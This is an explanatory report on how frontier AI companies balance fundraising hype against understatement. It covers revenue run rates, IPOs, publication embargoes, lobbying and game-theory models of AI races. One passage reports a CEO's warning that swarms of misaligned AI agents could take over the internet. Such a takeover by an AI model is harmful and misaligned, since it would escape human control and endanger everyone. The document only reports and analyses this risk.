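# Fundraising hype versus strategic understatement at frontier AI companies

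## What are frontier AI companies tempted to exaggerate, and what to play down?

Frontier AI companies train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The work is expensive. OpenAI alone was on course to burn $45 billion in cash during 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Investors fund companies they believe are ahead or soon will be, so each company has a reason to talk up its technology. Each also has reasons to play it down, because a company that looks far ahead may alarm governments into regulating it and may push competitors to spend more and take more risks to catch up.

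In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to persuade investors of its strength while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking the industry to slow down. On 12 September Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Six weeks later Anthropic filed its prospectus, the disclosure document a US company gives the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before first selling shares to the public. On 19 November, at the ceremony opening the day's trading on Nasdaq, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety. The shares opened 34% above their offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

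Amodei's two messages do not directly contradict each other, since he wanted all the companies to slow down together. But his first reason for slowing down was that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since the summer, which is also very good news for shareholders in an AI company.

The offering was the largest on record. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the marketed range of $70 to $78, and they began trading the next day under the symbol ANT (Anthropic, 2026). By the time the sale closed on 20 November, the underwriters (the banks that place the shares) had used an option to buy 147 million more. That brought the offering to 1.127 billion shares and about $93.5 billion. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders received the rest (Nairametrics, *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option*,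 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price, for a total of about $119.5 billion before fees. Reports from 18 and 19 November give $81.3 billion for the offering and $107.3 billion for the total because the banks had not yet used their option.

The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar claims on its shares. Investors sought nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. They also report the advice Amodei called the best he had received along the way: "Never let your company be worth a single dollar more than it's really worth."

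### Five audiences for one statement

A capability claim is a statement about what a company's AI can do now or will soon do. Investors, recruits, governments, customers and rivals all act on such claims, and each group can help or hurt the company.

AI companies need investors to pay for computers, and investors can refuse. OpenAI set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by 1 December it was still looking for buyers for up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion (Exame, *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões*, 2026). Companies also need recruits and staff with scarce skills, who can go elsewhere and say why. Two Anthropic researchers left and gave their reasons in the weeks before Amodei's essay (Singh, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Governments can buy a company's models, restrict them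 or blacklist them. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in 2026 after Amodei refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

Customers provide revenue, which can stop growing when a new model disappoints them. OpenAI's sales barely grew in October and November, largely because of the weak reception of its GPT-6.2 model, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Rivals can offer a company little except restraint, but they can take away its position. Rival acceleration is the extra spending, speed or risk-taking of competitors who learn that they are behind.

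A company cannot easily tell these groups different things, because they read the same announcements and private messages tend to leak. OpenAI acknowledged this in June 2026, when it confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC and then announced the submission on its own website. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) quotes the notice: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." That same month, chief executive Sam Altman wrote to employees on the company's internal chat about when OpenAI might list, and the press soon obtained the message. In August, CNBC learned what the finance chief had said on the subject at a staff meeting.

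Public writing spreads even faster. In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move too slowly for a technology that went in four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The complaint was about governments, but engineers choosing an employer and fund managers choosing stocks could read it too. Altman and Elon Musk, who founded xAI and runs SpaceX, answered Amodei's September essay within a day.

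Some listeners are both investors and competitors. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* notes that Google competes with Anthropic while also being its shareholder, supplier and reseller. Google's stake was 13.7% after the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Anthropic risked informing a competitor when it sought Google's investment, unless Google keeps the people who manage its stakes apart from the people who build its models.

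A claim such as "our next model is far better than anything on the market" may raise the company's share price and attract engineers. But it may also lead customers to put off buying the current model, draw questions from regulators and help a competitor's research chief argue for a bigger budget.

### What a company can be loud or quiet about

How far an AI company can exaggerate or understate without being caught depends a good deal on how well outsiders can check the claim.

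Claims about present capability, meaning what the models already on sale can do, are the easiest to check. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it advertised the model as better than earlier ones at coding and other professional work. Any paying customer could test that immediately, so exaggerating what a released model can do does not work for long. Neither does playing it down, since rivals can buy access too.

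A company has the most room to overstate or hide what a model can do before its release, because nobody outside the company can run it. In June OpenAI's research lead, Jakub Pachocki, called a forthcoming model codenamed 5.6 a big step up from GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. He may well have been right, but outsiders couldn't test the claim until the release.

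Outsiders can partly check claims about the speed of progress by comparing successive releases, but the rest depends on what happens inside the laboratories. Amodei attributed the recent acceleration mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. A company can measure how much of its own research its models are doing, but outsiders mostly have to rely on what it chooses to publish.

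Computing power is more tangible, since it involves contracts and buildings. Anthropic disclosed about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Such large figures suggest to investors that a company will be able to train bigger models than its competitors. But competitors also learn how much they have to match, and a nervous investor may focus mainly on the expense.

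People treat revenue as evidence of capability, though it is not strictly a capability claim, and companies can present it in more or less flattering ways. They favour annualized revenue, or the run rate, which scales up the revenue of a recent short period to a full year. Revenue of $1 billion in a month becomes a run rate of $12 billion. For a fast-growing company, this figure is far higher than the revenue it has earned in any actual year. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, while its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. Four such quarters would come to about $68 billion, and the company's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion. All these figures can be accurate, but a reader's impression depends on which one they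 see first. OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so the two companies' run rates may not be comparable.

Forecasts are the hardest claims to check, because no one can test them when they are published. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times its forecast for 2026. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Although the first forecast is meant to reassure and the second to alarm, both imply that AI is about to become much more powerful.

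A company can publicize its revenue and data centres, which impress investors, while saying nothing about a training method that a competitor could copy. Its tone can also change from one document to another. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the prospectus made Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible and played down the danger of its technology, only weeks after Amodei had written about swarms taking over the internet. Other readers, however, were struck by how much space the prospectus gave to catastrophe.

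### Hype, understatement, withholding and concealment

Hype here means capability claims stronger than the speaker's evidence supports, whether or not they are unlawful. A claim can be hype even if the speaker sincerely believes it, but not if good evidence supports it, however astonishing it sounds. Hype is hard to prove from outside because much of the evidence is in the company's own test results. Amodei complains that Anthropic's warnings about risk get it "accused of hype". The accusation is understandable, because a warning that a product may soon be dangerously powerful is also a claim that it may soon be powerful. Quartz observed that an earlier Amodei essay on the dangers of AI also reads as a positioning statement. Whether such warnings are hype depends on what Anthropic's researchers have seen, not on whether the company benefits commercially.

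A company understates when it presents itself as less advanced than it is. How advanced it is can be measured by its technical lead, which is how far its best model or method, released or not, is ahead of its rivals', usually counted in months. For example, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months. A technical lead is different from a commercial lead. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put Anthropic in "pole position" ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, largely because of its early focus on business customers, but such a ranking is weak evidence of what each company had in its laboratory.

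Suppose a company sells a model about as good as its rivals' but has finished an unreleased one that is six months ahead. It can hide this lead in several ways.

The simplest way to play down a new model is to talk about the current product and never mention the new one. If journalists ask, the company can say vaguely that research is going well and that it will share more in due course. It can also tell a half-truth, a statement that is literally true but misleads by omission. For example, "Our model performs about as well as the other leading models" is accurate about the model on sale but leaves out the better one. The most extreme option is a false denial, in which the company states that it has nothing better than what customers can already use.

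Delayed release is more about what a company does than what it says, and it can accompany any of these. Withholding means not releasing a model, whether or not the company announces that the model exists. People often confuse it with concealment, which means keeping outsiders from learning that a model or result exists, or how strong it is. A company can withhold a model without concealing it by publishing its test scores, and may even gain a reputation for strength. OpenAI did much the same with its draft prospectus in June, when it announced the document but didn't publish it. A company can also conceal without withholding, for instance by releasing a weakened version of a model and not disclosing what the full version can do.

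To keep a model hidden through silence, a company only needs its employees not to talk about it, though this gets harder as more people use the model in their daily work. A denial requires someone to make a false statement, which a single leaked test result could expose.

### Who is listed and who is private

How much a company may keep to itself depends partly on whether the public can buy its shares. A listed company must file regular public reports with the SEC. Private companies also make promises to investors, but they have more freedom to choose what everyone else sees.

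As of December 2026, most American frontier AI companies are publicly traded. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft have been for years. xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX went public in June, raising about $86 billion including additional shares, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Falls Over 9% Day After Record IPO*. Anthropic went public in November. Several news reports call it the first frontier AI developer to do so, which is true only among companies that do little else.

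OpenAI remains private and now aims to go public in the first half of 2027. In September, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that when Fortune asked Altman about timing, he answered, "I would say not 2026". His public reason was that OpenAI still had work to do on safety. In a June message to staff, which The Decoder reported, he had also said that self-improving AI might bring changes nobody foresees, and that OpenAI might have "good reasons to be a private company" while they happen. Freedom from the reporting required of public companies could be one of those reasons, but there are more ordinary explanations for the delay. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026) relays a New York Times account in which OpenAI's advisers worried about volatile markets and SpaceX's falling share price, and Altman refused to list below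 a trillion-dollar valuation.

The listed companies also differ in how much they depend on AI. Anthropic earns substantially all of its revenue from it, whereas Alphabet and Meta also sell advertising and SpaceX launches rockets. A disappointing model, or a rumour of a brilliant one, should therefore move Anthropic's share price more than Alphabet's, which gives Anthropic's executives more to gain or lose from how advanced their company appears.

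## What do investors, recruits and governments reward?

In early 2023, TechCrunch obtained the pitch deck of Anthropic, then a two-year-old start-up trying to catch OpenAI. Anthropic wanted to raise $5 billion over two years and enter a dozen major industries, according to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023). It planned to spend a billion dollars within 18 months developing a "frontier model", Claude-Next, which it said would be ten times more powerful than the AI of the day. According to TechCrunch, the deck also contained a forecast that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch later.

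That forecast is a good argument for investing early. An investor who believes it has to invest before the winner is clear, because after that the winner's shares will be very expensive. The forecast especially suited Anthropic because it explained why a company that was behind needed billions immediately. But a rival who believes it has just as much reason to hurry, and once TechCrunch obtained the slides, every rival could read about them.

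It is too early to say whether the forecast was right, though Anthropic itself has come from behind commercially, if not necessarily in technology. Its quarterly revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, at $11.5 billion against $6.7 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). The promise about Claude-Next is harder to judge because "ten times more powerful" could refer to computing power, test scores or usefulness. An investor would struggle to show afterwards that Anthropic had missed the target.

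OpenAI's founders worried about looking too small when they set it up as a non-profit in late 2015. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk, another co-founder, advised them by email to announce a $1 billion commitment "to avoid sounding hopeless". He also offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide, so the figure had some backing when he suggested it. In the end Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. This account comes from OpenAI (2024), which published the emails while Musk was suing it and had a strong incentive to pick ones that embarrassed him.

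### OpenAI's two revenue figures

By 2026, investors could consider large sales as well as pitch decks. You and Bye (2026) calculated in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's revenue run rate had tripled in a year, to over $40 billion in late August. They thought OpenAI and Anthropic were growing at least about as fast as any company of their size ever had.

On 29 September, Axios reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's run rate was almost $70 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) reported that this was 70% more than at the start of the third quarter. Nine days later, the Financial Times described documents in which OpenAI had given its backers a figure of close to $50 billion for the end of September. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* noted that OpenAI was in the middle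 of its autumn fundraising.

Accounts differ on where the extra $20 billion came from. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the gap came mainly from an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic, which counts sales made through cloud partners such as Amazon as revenue, while OpenAI does not. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had indicated the higher figure to investors at a separate event.

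Exame's *Receita da OpenAI se aproxima de US$ 50 bilhões, diz Financial Times* (2026) sets out the Financial Times' version, in which the investors themselves raised OpenAI's figure to make it comparable with Anthropic's and arrived at $40 billion in August. OpenAI then told them that revenue had grown by more than 70%, and they combined the two numbers. Multiplying $40 billion by 1.7 gives $68 billion, the figure CNBC had reported. If this is what happened, the investors may also have counted some growth twice, because the 70% ran from the start of July and the $40 billion dated from August.

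It matters who calculated the $70 billion figure. If OpenAI presented it, the company used a more flattering method than its usual one while asking for money. If the investors worked it out themselves, OpenAI at most left a wrong impression uncorrected for nine days.

OpenAI's quarterly revenue offers a rough check on the two run-rate figures. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, about 50% more than in the second. If the annual run rate rose steadily by 70% over those three months to $50 billion, it would have started at about $29 billion and averaged about $40 billion, which comes to $10 billion for the quarter. The same growth ending at $70 billion would imply nearly $14 billion. The $50 billion figure therefore fits OpenAI's usual way of counting. The $70 billion figure could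 still be roughly right on Anthropic's method, but only if OpenAI's partners were selling about $20 billion a year of its products that OpenAI leaves out of its own total.

None of these figures comes from published, audited accounts. Accounting rules do not define the run rate, and Jin's quarterly numbers come from documents that OpenAI gave its investors. Yet people who had never seen those documents traded on the numbers. Shares in Nvidia, Oracle and the data-centre company CoreWeave fell on the day the lower figure came out, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*.

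OpenAI settled for less money and a lower valuation than it had wanted. In November it closed on about $11 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* later put the sum at $15 billion, half of the original target. The Hindustan Times report gives causes other than the revenue confusion: a fall in AI shares, concern about infrastructure spending, and the prospect of new obstacles to data centres after the US midterm elections. The reduced valuation was still 47% above the one OpenAI had obtained in March.

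### Do stronger claims bring in more money?

Investors disagree so widely about what these companies are worth that a persuasive claim can easily sway them. In the first full week of October, Reuters reported that Anthropic might list at more than $2 trillion, while the research firm New Constructs valued it at $150 billion. Both estimates depend mostly on profits that Anthropic hasn't made yet. When expectations differ this much, news of a new model could reasonably change investors' minds a good deal.

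A high valuation can also impress people more than it should. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) traces how OpenAI reached a valuation of $852 billion in March. The Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed to buy $30 billion of preferred shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. Adding the $122 billion raised in the whole round gives $852 billion. But SoftBank described only its own investment, not the terms of everyone else's shares. Preferred shares usually carry extra rights, such as repayment ahead of ordinary shareholders, so their price can overstate what other shares are worth.

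The amounts raised also need careful reading. OpenAI's $122 billion was committed capital, which investors had promised but not necessarily paid. Anthropic's $65 billion round of May 2026 included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed.

There are too few frontier AI companies for a statistical study of how their claims affect their funding, but there is some evidence from ordinary listed companies. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) compares what Chinese companies said publicly about their AI capability with what they actually invested in the technology. A large gap between claims and investment counts as "AI washing". The companies that did this most had significantly positive cumulative abnormal returns in the three to six months after disclosure, meaning their shares did better than general market movements would predict.

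This suggests that exaggeration can raise a company's share price for a while, at least among investors who know only what the company publishes. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose large backers can ask to try a model before they invest. The companies that talk most about AI may also be in fashionable businesses whose shares would have risen anyway. A higher share price brings a company no cash until it sells new shares or uses them to pay staff or buy other firms. The study also finds that industries with more AI washing later produced fewer high-quality inventions, measured by patents.

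### Raising money in private

A company that wants to raise money without alerting its rivals can try to persuade a few investors privately. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab both raised billions while publishing very little, and before either had a product on sale. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. It raised $1 billion that September and reportedly another $2 billion in the spring of 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion.

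The founders' reputations were probably a large part of the attraction. Sutskever and Murati had held senior technical jobs at OpenAI while it built the models behind ChatGPT, and competitors could not copy that experience by reading about it. In private meetings, founders can also describe a research plan or show an early result to people who have agreed to keep it confidential. US fraud law applies to those meetings too, but rivals cannot scrutinize the claims as they would a public announcement. An investor who hears from only one laboratory may have little idea whether its result is unusual.

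Investors have to take more on trust when a company publishes little. A famous founder can win that trust more easily than an unknown one, so not every company can raise money this way. The approach also tends to work best before a company has customers, who will form their own view of its technology.

Private material often becomes public. Besides the 2023 pitch deck and OpenAI's 2026 revenue documents, The Daily Upside's *Trillion-Dollar Questions Bubble to the Top for OpenAI* describes several cases from around 2025. The New York Times had seen internal documents in which OpenAI expected annual revenue to reach $100 billion in 2029, but Altman later said publicly that it could do so in 2027. The Information had seen OpenAI's disclosure to investors that it earned $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025. Altman was saying that full-year revenue would be "well more" than $13 billion, which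 would require the second half to bring in more than twice as much as the first.

A leak like this lets outsiders compare an executive's optimism with what the company tells its backers. The comparison doesn't always show that the executive was wrong. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 later came close to what Altman had said, though it is still only a forecast.

Most of these leaks were about revenue, losses and spending plans, though the 2023 deck also showed that Anthropic was planning a much larger model. None seems to have revealed how to train one. Investors may see few technical details, or financial reporters may not ask for them. Either way, a company can brief its investors and still have a fair chance of protecting its methods, even if the press reports its plans.

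### Researchers who want to publish

AI companies also compete for researchers, and many researchers want credit for their work. On 2 January 2016, about three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the technology, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

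OpenAI quoted that much of the email in its 2024 post about the dispute with Musk, but cut the sentence short. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* includes the rest, in which Sutskever added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". TheWrap concluded that openness had mostly been a recruiting tactic. That goes a little further than the email, in which Sutskever says only that openness helped with recruitment. But he clearly expected the company to publish less once it had more to protect.

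Apple had long treated its researchers' findings as trade secrets. In December 2016 its director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, who had joined from Carnegie Mellon University two months earlier, announced at a conference in Barcelona that its AI staff would start publishing. According to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016), he said the aim was to attract and keep talented people. Engadget's *Apple will publish its AI research* (2016) offers the same motive as a guess, pending an explanation from Apple.

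Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research, told Business Insider that secrecy put researchers off because "the currency of the career as a scientist is the intellectual impact". A researcher who spends several years at a secretive company may leave with nothing to show the next employer. *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper* (Reisinger, 2016) reported that Apple's first paper appeared online before the end of the month. The researchers had submitted it for review on 15 November, so Apple had evidently begun to relax its rules before Salakhutdinov announced the change.

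A research paper can be more convincing to a recruit than an advertisement, because other specialists can examine the work. But competitors can also learn the method from a good paper. An announcement that promotes a result without explaining the method reveals less, but it does little for a scientist who wants colleagues to understand her work.

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had a long tradition of publishing but later decided to cut back. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported stricter vetting of papers, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes rules including a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals before publication.

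A six-month delay is a compromise between the scientist's wishes and the company's. The scientist can still publish, although another team may publish the same idea first. Google gets to use the method for six months before competitors can read about it, which is a long time in an industry where companies measure their leads in months.

Researchers also said DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed poorly, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Leaving out bad results makes a company look stronger than it is, even if every paper it publishes is accurate. But the researchers said DeepMind had also held back findings about weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a company that only wanted to look better than its rivals would have published. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel.

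Secretive companies can still hire good people. Sutskever recruited researchers to Safe Superintelligence, which publishes almost nothing, and money and the chance to work with a famous scientist presumably helped. A company without a star founder may find it harder to make up for a ban on publishing.

### What OpenAI told the White House

Governments can give an AI company contracts, faster building permits and protection from laws it dislikes. In March 2025, OpenAI sent a 15-page submission to the White House, which was collecting proposals for a national AI plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, introduced it with a letter full of confidence in the technology. He described America's AI sector as world-leading and approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He wrote that more than 400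 million people were using ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had shown that a model becomes more capable when it has more computing power while answering a question, not only during training.

Lehane then makes an argument that would appeal to investors as much as officials. He says a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. If the first such gain costs $1 billion, the next costs about $10 billion and the one after that about $100 billion, which sounds like a reason to stop spending fairly soon.

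Lehane says OpenAI believes the social and economic value of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". Costs rise exponentially with intelligence, so if the value rises faster still, each gain remains worth buying however expensive it gets. The case for ever larger spending depends on this belief, but Lehane offers no measurements to support it.

One of his examples is also unusually favourable. He says the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and cites a 150-fold fall in price between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At the tenfold annual rate, the price would have fallen only about twentyfold over that period.

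The letter's tone is much less comfortable when Lehane turns to China. He says America still leads, but warns that "our lead is not wide and is narrowing". His evidence is R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January, though he says its reasoning is at best on par with that of several American models.

A narrow lead helps to justify nearly everything OpenAI asks for. It wants the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws, at a time when state legislators had introduced 781 AI-related bills. It wants tax credits and government purchase guarantees for data centres, and quicker security clearances so AI companies can work on classified projects. It also wants to keep training models on copyrighted material. According to the submission, the race is "effectively over" if Chinese developers can use all the data they like and American companies can't. Officials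 might feel less urgency about these requests if they thought America was years ahead, and they might wonder why they should back OpenAI if they thought America had already lost.

Boasting about OpenAI's progress is consistent with worrying about America's lead, because OpenAI could be improving very quickly while DeepSeek improved even faster. The submission does not cover how far OpenAI was ahead of Google or Anthropic, which is the comparison OpenAI's investors would care about most.

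It is also unclear whether OpenAI was understating the American lead. Anyone could download R1 and test it against the American models on sale. But that test would leave out any models American companies had finished but not released, so the real gap may have been wider than outsiders could see.

OpenAI's submission proposed a voluntary partnership in which AI companies would keep the federal government informed about risks and their most advanced capabilities. In return, the companies would get relief from state rules and strong protection for the information they shared. A company could then impress the government with an unreleased model without showing it to competitors.

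## Why would a company that is ahead want to look as if it were not?

OpenAI's proposal to brief officials in confidence makes sense only if competitors could do some harm with the same information. The usual fear is that rivals would speed up, which could erase the leader's head start and cut short safety testing across the industry. That would cost the leader money, and the harm to everyone else could be much greater if AI is as dangerous as some of these companies say.

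### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this fear into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works properly with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing one.

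A team that builds a successful AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If one team succeeds, the others get 1 − e, where e is their "enmity", a measure of how much they mind losing. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. They find that the teams' caution depends on what they know about each other. The table gives their formulas for n teams, where x is a team's capability and Δ is the gap between the best team and the second best. Safety levels are capped at 1. The last column applies the formulas to two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2.

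| What teams know | Safety level of the winner | Risk of disaster in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | μ / (en) | 0% |
| Only their own capability | x / (en − e + 1) | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ / e | 42% |

Suppose the stronger team in the example has a capability of 1.6. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.8 regardless of its rival's. If all capabilities are public and the rival is at 1.5, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1, because if it were any more cautious, the rival could overtake it by being reckless. But if the rival is at only 0.4, the leader knows it can't be overtaken and chooses full safety.

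So public knowledge of capabilities makes close races far more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. In this example the added danger outweighs the added safety, but it doesn't always. With enmity and maximum capability both at 0.5, the risk is 67% when everything is public and 78% when each team knows only its own capability.

The model is stronger evidence that making teams' positions public can be dangerous than that a leader should hide its lead. It compares worlds where every team's position is public with worlds where none is, and no team can choose to hide or bluff. Capability is also fixed, so a team that learns it is behind can take more risks but can't raise more money. In the model, a leader also makes the world safer by revealing a very large lead.

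The best team also always wins if everyone knows where they stand. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its model has two competing states and a "decisiveness" number that sets how reliably better performance leads to victory. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time at a decisiveness of 6, but barely more than half the time at 1.

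When luck plays a larger part in the race, a team gains less by cutting corners, and both sides become more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only if the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two at a decisiveness of about 6. Teams that don't know their own capability are never worse off than teams that do, though no AI company is likely to be in that position.

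A lead in frontier AI has not looked very decisive so far. Companies have repeatedly overtaken each other, and falling a few months behind has not forced any of them out. That would change if AI began to do most of the work of building better AI, as Amodei expects, because a small lead might then grow quickly. AI companies therefore have a stronger case for secrecy in the races they expect than they have had so far.

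Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War cases that fit the argument for keeping quiet. The United States neglected its satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a comparable race.

The American missile programme fits the case for understatement less well. Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the Americans had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. Khrushchev's boasting caused much of the overestimate, but it was believable because his real numbers were secret. If a company says nothing about its progress, its competitors have to guess, and frightened ones may guess too high.

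### Making rivals give up

Economists who study patent races have found a reason for a leader to advertise its position. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) considers two firms trying to make the same discovery in a market big enough to repay only one firm's research. If the firm behind has no way of getting ahead, it does best to drop out immediately, even if it started only a day late and has almost as good a chance of making the discovery. It can foresee that the leader will be first to reach the point where carrying on is profitable.

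The follower stays in the race if it has some chance of "leapfrogging", or becoming the favourite. It might do so by completing an early stage of the research first, or by catching up unseen if each firm learns of the other's progress only after a delay. As that delay shrinks to nothing, the follower loses that chance and leaves. In this model, then, secrecy can keep a weak competitor in the race.

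In other models, effort depends on the distance between the firms. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) shows that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) also finds that both firms step up their research if the follower catches up.

Laboratory experiments only partly support this theory. Kassab and Xie (2025) had pairs of volunteers compete in a simulated patent race. Players who were level invested most, leaders somewhat less and followers least. But *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, an earlier test of Harris and Vickers's theory, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and that followers' investment did not dwindle as the gap widened. Volunteers playing for small sums are a poor stand-in for Google, but the experiments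 suggest that followers can be more stubborn than the theory predicts.

A leader that wants to discourage its competitors has to tell them something convincing, which may also help them. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models this choice. A firm that has finished the first stage of its research decides at the same time whether to publish the result and whether to pay for the second stage. Publishing shows that the firm intends to continue, which may persuade its rival to quit, but the rival can also use part of the result. For example, if the leader's result is worth 0.8, the follower's is worth 0.4, and publication lets the follower gain a quarter of the difference, the follower's result rises to 0.5.

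If the second stage is cheap and competition is not too fierce, nothing the leader publishes will deter the rival, so the leader keeps its result secret. If the second stage is very expensive, publication always deters the rival. At intermediate costs, with weak competition and enough leakage, the leader publishes moderately good results and hides its best ones, because the rival would learn too much from them. When a company following this strategy is furthest ahead, it will look less advanced than it is.

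Gill also finds that silence may not mislead the follower. When competition is strong and costs are moderate, the follower assumes that a silent leader is pressing on, and it behaves as cautiously as if the leader had published. AI companies can reason the same way if they all know that laboratories keep their best models to themselves for a while. They will not then take a competitor's silence to mean that it has no new model.

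A very hostile rival may not give up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when countries use a new technology before they know how to make it safe. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, the one behind holds off unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the result reverses when hostility is high, so that a wider gap means more risk. A company whose managers think that losing would ruin them, or put the world in the wrong hands, might also take more risks as it falls further behind.

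### When hiding pays

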